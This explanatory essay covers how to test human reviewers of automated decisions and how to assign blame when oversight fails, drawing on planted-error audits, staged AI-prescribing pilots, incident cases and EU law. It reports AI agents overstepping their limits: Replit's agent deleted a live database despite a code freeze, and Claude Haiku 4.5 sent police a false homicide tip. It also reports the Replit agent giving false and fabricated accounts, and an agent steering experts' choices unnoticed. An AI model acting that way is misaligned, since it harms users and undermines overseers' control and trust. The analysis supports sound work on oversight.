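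Projected images can also show when detection gets worse. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study that used data from these images at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, the share of prohibited items that officers detected fell by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on.

### Planting errors in an agent's queue

A company can run the same kind of test on the clerk who approves refunds above £100. The best planted errors are usually mistakes the agent has already made, with the names and dates changed. The company can add faults it fears but has not yet seen, such as a customer reusing a photograph of a broken lamp from an earlier claim. It should plant the kinds of error it relies on the clerk to stop, because catching 200 arithmetic errors does not show that the clerk can recognise fraud.

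Before the clerk is tested, someone who knows the work should review each claim that contains a planted fault, with unlimited time but only the information on the clerk's screen. If that person can't find the fault, the clerk needs better information, and testing the clerk's attention would be pointless.

The company also has to decide how often to plant errors. Suppose the clerk reviews 200 claims a day. Planting two a day, or 1%, would produce 20 in two working weeks but take about five months to reach 200. Planting 20 a day would take only two weeks, but the test would overstate how well the clerk usually does, because people miss fewer faults when faults are common, as in the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. If the company has five clerks, it can plant two a day for each of them and reach 200 in a month, but it then learns the average share of errors the team catches rather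 than any one clerk's share.

Even at 1%, planted errors may be more common than real ones and keep reviewers more alert. This helps while the planting continues, but if the company stops after a successful test, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than the test measured.

Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. Their supervisor shouldn't know the timing either, since a supervisor who wants the team to do well may drop a hint. Planted claims need a plausible customer history and an ordinary place in the queue. The software must cancel any planted request that a reviewer approves, so that no money goes out and no planted command runs. It should reveal the test right after the decision, so that the reviewer can learn from it and doesn't spend an hour investigating a fictional customer.

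The company should spread the planted errors across the clerk's shift and record how long the clerk has been working when each one appears. If 200 errors are split evenly over four quarters of the shift, each quarter has only 50, so a difference of less than about 16 percentage points in the share caught between two quarters could easily be chance. A company that mainly worries about tired reviewers should plant more errors near the end of the shift.

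#### How much 20 or 200 errors can show

Suppose the clerk catches 80% of the planted errors. The more errors the company planted, the more precisely it can estimate the clerk's true catch rate from that result.

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

After 20 errors, the company cannot tell a clerk who misses two in five from one who misses one in twelve. Ten times as many errors would make the range of plausible miss rates only about three times narrower, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of errors.

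#### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

The company should set its pass mark before it sees any results, because almost any result can seem acceptable to someone who has already paid for the agent. It can base the mark on the loss it is willing to bear. At 200 claims a day for 250 days, the clerk reviews 50,000 claims a year. If 1% are false and each would cost £300, the false claims are worth £150,000. If the company can accept losing at most £30,000 of that, the clerk has to catch at least 80% of the false claims.

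Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above 80% is stricter than requiring a score of 80%. The clerk would have to catch 20 out of 20 planted errors, or at least 172 out of 200. The company should also set a limit for false alarms and write down what it will do if the clerk fails, such as halving the queue or moving the decision to an automatic check. Otherwise it may just retrain the clerk and repeat the test until someone passes by luck.

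### Decisions with no right answer

Planted errors can test reviewers only when the tester knows the right answer, but reviewers also approve decisions that have more than one reasonable answer, such as how a report should measure success. Companies commonly assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make these decisions themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the randomised trial in which Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption by having 50 analysts work with a coding agent.

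The analysts specialised in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four analytical choices they made along the way: whether to measure yield by land or by cost, which of two standard methods of comparison to use, which farms to include, and whether to give large farms more weight.

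A coin flip set the agent's preference on each of these choices, and also on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants did not know about the coin flips. If they had decided independently, the flips would have made no difference to their choices. The effect can be expressed as

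influence = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

This measure would be zero for people who ignore the agent and 100 points for people who always follow it. On the four analytical choices it was 72 points, which is equivalent to participants following the agent on 86% of choices.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, so some participants probably had no opinion to give up. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

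Asking people how they decided would not have revealed this, because only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. No participant suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's opinions, and those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

The result for the final recommendation was weaker. The coin flip moved it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), so the trial doesn't establish that the agent directly influenced the decision the cooperative cared about. The agent may have influenced it indirectly. The options it favoured on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, and with 50 participants it is better treated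 as a reason to run another trial.

They publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing what it would show, and registering late gives less protection. This casts little doubt on a result as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline ones.

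The trial used one task with invented data. Its participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The agent also had instructions to take a side, which agents would not normally have. But an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so an ordinary agent may push all its users in the same direction.

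#### Why following the agent was not shown to be a mistake

Both options were always defensible, so the trial measured influence rather than accuracy. Researchers normally measure overreliance by counting how often people accept a wrong recommendation, which was impossible here. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms can sensibly adopt a colleague's suggestion.

The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. If the two groups were comparable, a company would have gotten sounder analyses by using the agent, regardless of how much its analysts deferred to it.

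People can follow an AI adviser just as readily when it is wrong. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Advisers secretly aiming to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and most participants still called them helpful. The participants were not experts reviewing work in their own field, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experts, but feeling helped is poor evidence of good advice.

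A company that treats a signature as a second opinion could run a small version of the analyst trial. It could take 50 small purchases, using only those where either of two suppliers would be acceptable, randomise which supplier the agent recommends, and compare the buyers' choices. Turner's advice to analysts also suggests an easier check, which is whether the person signing can first explain how the conclusion would change if they had chosen differently.

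### Releasing an agent in stages

A company can also start with people checking everything and reduce the checks as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Nolla Health, an American company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

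| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None given |

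To move to the next stage, the system must agree with the doctors in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. This is a strength of the pilot, because the company cannot relax the checks just because things seem to be going well.

#### What a clean record allows

Suppose the doctors find no errors at all in the first 100 prescriptions. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the system makes an error with probability p each time, the chance of seeing none in n prescriptions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

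(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical "rule of three", a system that makes no errors in 100 prescriptions could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%. With no errors in 500, the rate could still be about 0.6%, or 60 errors in every 10,000 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for a mild cream, but not for a drug that can kill. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has larger stages. Doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% in the first stage and 0.3% in the second.

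Nolla's system can pass without agreeing with the doctors on every prescription. If it agrees with them on exactly 95 of the first 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement runs from about 89% to 98%. Requiring no serious adverse events adds little at this stage, because acne creams should rarely cause them even if the system often picks the wrong one.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. That many cases could support a much more precise estimate if they resembled Utah's patients and somebody knew the right treatment for each. Fadul also hopes to extend the programme to patients as young as 13. Results from adults would provide little evidence about these younger patients, and a major update to the AI model would weaken the evidence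 from earlier prescriptions.

#### Why this does not test the doctors

The stages measure how often the system and the doctors agree, and agreement, like an approval rate, rises when doctors miss errors. Suppose the system gets 6 of the first 100 prescriptions wrong. Attentive doctors would reject all 6, agreement would be 94%, and the pilot would stay in its first stage. Doctors who noticed only half of the errors would reject 3, agreement would be 97%, and the pilot would move on.

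Requiring two doctors helps, since one may notice what the other misses. But if both see the system's prescription first, it may influence both. The doctors at least have time for each patient. With 100 patients over four weeks or more, they see no more than about five per working day on average, while Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

The company could test the doctors by adding invented patients with wrong prescriptions, such as a retinoid cream for someone who has said she is pregnant. It could also have the doctors choose a treatment for some real patients before seeing the system's choice. Either test would show whether the doctors agree with the system 95% of the time because its choices are good or because they approve them too quickly.

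By the third stage, patients depend much less on the doctors. Suppose the system then issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. The 10% sample would contain one of the ten errors on average, and in about one month in three it would contain none. If the error rate rose to 5%, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one error, and probably about five. Sampling can therefore reveal that a system has got worse, but it cannot protect most patients. By the test for automation abuse, that is acceptable only if the earlier stages have shown that the system is safe enough without a doctor's approval.

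Outsiders should also be able to check the results. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring its own system, but allows it to share anonymised patient data with state-vetted outside auditors. The office also receives monthly reports. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results for the first five months came from a small sample reviewed by the company's own doctors, and that the state has started an independent review.

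### Objections to testing reviewers

Planted errors are a form of surveillance. Staff may reasonably feel the company is trying to trick them, especially if they suspect it will use the results to decide whom to fire. A frightened reviewer may stop too many requests or spend the day trying to spot tests.

The company can avoid much of this by explaining the method before it starts, agreeing with staff on who will see the results, and reporting them only for the team as a whole. Individual scores would also be unreliable. With 20 errors per person, two equally good clerks could easily score 70% and 90%, so ranking them would mostly reward luck. A company that needs to assess individuals, as airports sometimes do, has to collect far more data on each person. Some discomfort will remain, but without the test, a clerk would be responsible for stopping fraud when nobody knows whether anyone could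 do it under those conditions. A poor result can also help the clerk, because it is evidence that the queue should be shorter.

People also adapt to whatever a company measures. Reviewers can raise their catch rate by rejecting more claims, but this would show up in the false-alarm rate. They can learn to recognise planted claims and warn one another. Managers have even more opportunity to cheat, since they can plant obvious faults or run the test on a quiet morning. Someone who gains nothing from a good score should therefore choose the faults and their timing, and replace faults once reviewers have seen them.

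The objection that planted errors are artificial is harder to answer. Some projected threat images look unnatural, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may make the method less effective. A reviewer may likewise spot an invented refund claim because its customer has no earlier orders. The catch rate would then overstate how well reviewers catch real errors, and planting more errors would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. The company also cannot plant kinds of errors that nobody has thought of, so the catch rate does not cover them.

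A company can partly check whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones by having a second person independently review a random sample of real requests. Suppose the second reviewer finds 10 real errors, and the first had caught 8 of them. The first reviewer's catch rate on real errors is then roughly 80%, though ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The estimate is also probably too high, because both reviewers will have missed some errors that are hard for everybody. If it is still far below the catch rate for planted errors, the planted errors were too easy.

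Real errors discovered later, through a customer's complaint or an audit, provide another comparison. For each one, the company can look up whether a reviewer approved it and how long the review took. It should then add a disguised version of the error to the next test.

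## Deciding who is responsible when oversight fails

Suppose a clerk approves a false refund claim, the company loses £3,000, and a manager finds the clerk's name on the approval. The manager can tell from this who acted last, but not whether anyone else in that job would have stopped the claim. The company needs to know that before it chooses between retraining the clerk and changing the job.

### Four questions after an incident

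A reviewer can separate misuse from abuse by asking four questions. Where possible, the answers should come from records made before the incident, because people who know the outcome tend to think it was easy to foresee.

1. What did the organisation expect the person to do? What it told staff, auditors or customers is the best evidence.
2. Could a competent person have done it with the same time, workload, information and authority?
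3. Who set those conditions?
4. What warnings did the designer have, such as earlier incidents, complaints, test results or a queue too long to read?

The company can test the second question by putting the false claim into the ordinary queues of ten other clerks who have not heard about it and counting how many approve it. If nine do, the first clerk did what almost anyone would have done, but if only one does, whoever is reviewing the failure should look more closely at the first clerk. With ten people, nine approvals would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, but a rough answer is often enough. A company that already plants errors to test its reviewers can look up how often they catch this kind.

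If competent people would usually have succeeded, the failure was probably the operator's misuse or disuse. If they would usually have failed, responsibility moves to whoever set the conditions. That person committed abuse if they relied on the operator without testing whether the job was possible, or carried on despite warnings. A designer who tested the job but met a problem nobody could reasonably have foreseen made an honest mistake. One incident can have several of these causes, so a reviewer who finds one should still answer the remaining questions.

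### The 2013 antibiotic overdose

In July 2013, a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, 39 antibiotic pills instead of one. Robert Wachter, who ran hospital medicine there, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the error, as he explained in an interview with UCSF (2015).

By Wachter's account, the doctor meant to order one 160-milligram tablet. The hospital had set its ordering software to expect doses in milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kilograms, and Garcia weighed 38.6. When she typed "160", the software therefore calculated

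160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

Both the doctor and a pharmacist dismissed the software's warning about the dose. Alerts are so common at such hospitals that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them, according to MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), which outlines Wachter's series.

The order then went to a robot that packages pills, which the hospital had bought in 2010 for $7 million. The hospital's chief executive called it "the first important step in eliminating the potential for human error". Wachter, quoted on the blog Rough Type, describes how the robot packed the tablets as a single dose without pausing. A pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would almost certainly have noticed something wrong. Like the invoice clerk's habit of stopping at odd invoices, this check was nobody's official task, and it disappeared when a machine took over the handling.

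The nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months, noticed the unusual number of pills. According to GBH (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse but decided against it because that nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, which confirmed the order for 39 pills, and wondered whether the boy was on a research programme. He had a rare condition that caused repeated infections, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, which made an unusual prescription more believable than it would have been for most teenagers. She gave him the pills, which filled half a cup. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

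The nurse bears some responsibility. The hospital expected her to refuse a dangerous dose, and a competent nurse in her position could have done so, since she had the pills in front of her and doubted them. She misused the barcode scanner by treating it as a check on the order, when it could only check that the pills matched the order. The doctor and the pharmacist disused the alerts.

But the hospital had chosen the unit setting, tolerated so many alerts and removed the people who used to handle the pills. Its log full of dismissed alerts was also a sign that the alerts did not work. Unless someone had tested whether nurses would stop an order that a doctor, a pharmacist, a robot and a scanner had all passed, this was automation abuse. Punishing the nurse would have left the unit setting in place, where it could lead to the same error with another child who weighed 38 kilograms.

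Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* says the process could never have happened in the age of paper. That is true of this exact sequence of events, but handwritten prescriptions also led to many wrong doses.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building an app there for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing more, but the agent erased the live database.

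The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame Lemkin. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that an agent in development had deleted production (live) data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible."

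Tom's Hardware also quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A reviewer should give this very little weight, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not the reason is true. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data still existed.

Replit expected its user to give instructions and to notice trouble. But nobody could have stopped the deletion, because the agent ran it without asking, and the freeze Lemkin had ordered was only a written instruction that the agent could disregard. Replit created these conditions by letting the agent write to the live database while it was still developing the app. Software companies have long kept development and live databases separate to prevent a developer's mistakes from reaching real customers, so Replit could have known of the danger before the incident. Two days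 after Lemkin posted about the deletion, Masad announced that Replit had begun to separate the databases automatically. The quick repair shows that the safeguard was feasible, though it does not prove that Replit had been careless.

If Lemkin kept no copy of data he cared about, he also bears some of the responsibility, though a smaller part. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results. If he saw these before the deletion, he had more reason to make a copy.

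How much to expect of the user depends on whom Replit invited to do the job. A professional developer should know not to give an untested program access to a live database. But platforms like this one appeal to people who cannot program, who might not know that there are two kinds of database. The competent person in the second question has to be someone the designer recruited or sold to. By that standard, this was mostly abuse, because the user had to protect the data and the control he used did not work.

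### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report.

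The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its own account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

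Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. This seems right for the tip. The police found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Anthropic had not arranged for that filter. If the filter had let the tip through, oversight of the experiment would have fallen to a detective who knew nothing about it.

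The company attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation doesn't fit the tip well, because no restriction blocked the model. The employee who wrote the instructions had left the model to judge what counted as destructive. But that employee isn't solely to blame, because a company that runs agents on live websites can expect some instructions to have gaps.

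No one was in a position to stop the form from being submitted. If Anthropic relied on the instructions alone, the tip resulted from an engineering fault. If it relied on staff to find such actions in the logs, the failure was closer to automation abuse, unless the company had tested whether staff would find them in time. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", which suggests it had not confirmed this in July.

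Anthropic's public record contains no clear warning from before 18 July. But on 30 July the company reported cybersecurity incidents in other evaluations, which gave it a reason to search the logs of every test with internet access. The tip stayed undiscovered for another 60 days. Anthropic may have started searching at once and had a great many logs to read, but in that case it was collecting more than it could check.

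| | Hospital overdose | Replit deletion | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone expected of a person | Nurse refuses a dangerous dose | User gives instructions and notices trouble | Possibly, staff find bad actions in the logs |
| Could a competent person have done it? | Yes, but against every earlier check | Not once the agent had acted | Yes, but only after the tip had gone |
| Who set the conditions | Hospital | Replit | Anthropic |
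| Warnings | Alerts that staff routinely dismissed | Long-standing practice of separating live data | None clear beforehand; related incidents by 30 July |
| Responsibility of the nearest person | Some | Some, if he kept no copy | None evident |

### Moral crumple zones

Replit and Anthropic both publicly accepted that their systems had failed. *The downsides of automating health care*, a physician's blog post (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), commended the San Francisco hospital for publicising its error. Other organisations have let an employee take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

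One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. Yet managers had known for weeks about the faulty pipe that started the accident and kept the reactor running.

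The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had better information but a very confusing display. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly. A pilot raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had made things worse. All 228 people aboard died. News reports focused on the crew, though Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

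Elish also explains how official rules can produce this result. Under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. A company does something similar when it records that its agent "requested approval as designed".

Elish acknowledges that not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed in lawsuits and newspapers. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the publicity came after months of investigation. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes news immediately and they visibly could have done something. The two agent cases also fit the pattern poorly, perhaps because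 Lemkin was a customer with an audience and the police tip had no operator. A clerk whose employer writes the incident report is less able to dispute blame than Lemkin was.

The best reply to Elish is that some operators are careless, and blaming the designer gives them an excuse. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking down, and police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show on her phone. Anyone in her job could have left the phone alone. If companies blame design for every such failure, conscientious staff will reasonably wonder why they should be careful.

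Under the four questions, the driver could be at fault for looking away and Uber for making her the last safeguard. Watching a show was misuse, but even an attentive driver might not have braked in time after hours in which the car drove itself. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking, which Elish writes would have been expected to stop the car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

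Wachter's view is a sensible starting point for most incidents. In an extract on Longreads, he writes that good, competent people cause most errors while trying to do the right thing, so strengthening the system usually achieves more than trying to purge it of human error. This doesn't cover every error, and a clerk may still be responsible for approving fifty refunds without looking when nine colleagues, given the same queue, read theirs.

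### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

A rule that requires human oversight can create a crumple zone in advance, because it names a person to blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm and weigh other information.

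Green argues that the evidence supports none of these policies. Read literally, a ban on "solely" automated decisions allows any decision in which a human is nominally involved. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. None of the policies defined "meaningful" human oversight. Experiments also found that explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more, even when the advice is wrong.

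Green also argues that these rules make it easier to adopt flawed systems. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then tell critics that the staff check it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of its algorithm for assessing job seekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to give investigators such a system.

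Green concedes that the detective could still have investigated properly, and that a match that is usually wrong is a very good reason to do so. His evidence also has exceptions. He cites one himself, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. That fits the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining people and AI worked well where the people were better at the task than the AI.

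The strongest reply is that without such rules, an agency that wants an algorithm may adopt it anyway, and a person it wrongly refuses would have no official to appeal to and no breach of duty to challenge in court. Even a weak rule would give that person some basis for a challenge.

Green wants an agency to justify each high-stakes algorithm rather than simply remove people from the decision. Before using the algorithm, the agency would have to publish a written case with evidence that it suits the decision and that any human oversight works, then wait for public approval. This process could also legitimise a bad system, since a committee's approval is harder to challenge than a clerk's signature. But the demand for evidence is valuable even without public approval. A regulator could refuse to count a human check as a safeguard until someone has measured what it catches.

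### What the EU AI Act asks of designers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Both can make design decisions that affect oversight.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. This improves on rules that simply put a person in charge, because it makes designers plan for a known human weakness. But the requirement may not achieve much, because studies that Green cites found that the bias persists despite training and explicit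 instructions to verify the machine's output.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

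Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Suppose a European employer uses a high-risk system to reject job applicants, and a recruiter confirms each rejection at that pace. The software has a working override button and clear instructions, so its provider may well have complied with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The recruiter is competent, trained and free to disagree. A regulator would have to argue that someone with 1.2 seconds lacks the necessary "support" required by Article 26, and could use the logs to help prove the pace. That reading is reasonable, but the employer could dispute it because neither article sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

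Cigna's system, PxDx, would probably fall outside the Act even if the company used it in Europe. The list of high-risk uses covers health insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices, which does not obviously include refusing claims. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and PxDx compares claims with a list. Agents that write code, pay invoices or fill in web forms are not on the high-risk list either, so Article 14 would not have applied to Replit's deletion or the police tip. But a company that sets a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties under the Act as well as the deployer's.

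### Meaningful involvement under data-protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers simple software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green objects that a decision is no longer "solely" automated once a person rubber-stamps it.

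European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling therefore covers the company that calculates the score as well as the bank employee who reads it. Britain has since put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into its own law but has not specified how long a meaningful review takes.

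The Cigna pattern would probably fail these standards. The doctors had authority and competence, but if they never opened the files, as former employees said, they did not consider all the relevant data. A court could therefore treat the denials as solely automated.

That would not necessarily forbid them. Article 22 allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, with tighter limits for health data. In most of these cases, a patient could ask for a human to intervene. As Green points out, this leaves it to people to seek a remedy after the harm, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

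| Rule | Who has the duty | Do reviews lasting seconds break it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Probably not, if the reviewer could overrule the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Arguably, if "support" includes enough time |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision about the person | Probably, unless an exception allows full automation |

Review times and catch rates give regulators better evidence of oversight than how often reviewers agree with the system. Green notes that some guidance treats a reviewer who agrees too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. A company could satisfy that test by having its reviewers overrule a few correct decisions each week.

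### Who pays for the damage

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 provides for compensation. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot pay the victim less because someone else, such as a nurse, also made a mistake.

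This makes it easier to hold software makers liable than the managers who configure the software they buy. In the San Francisco case the hospital had chosen the unit setting, so a European patient in the same position might have to sue the hospital for negligence instead. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, which would rule out a claim for the loss of Lemkin's business contacts. For losses like his, the contract with the vendor largely determines who pays, so a company should read it before giving an agent the password to a live database.
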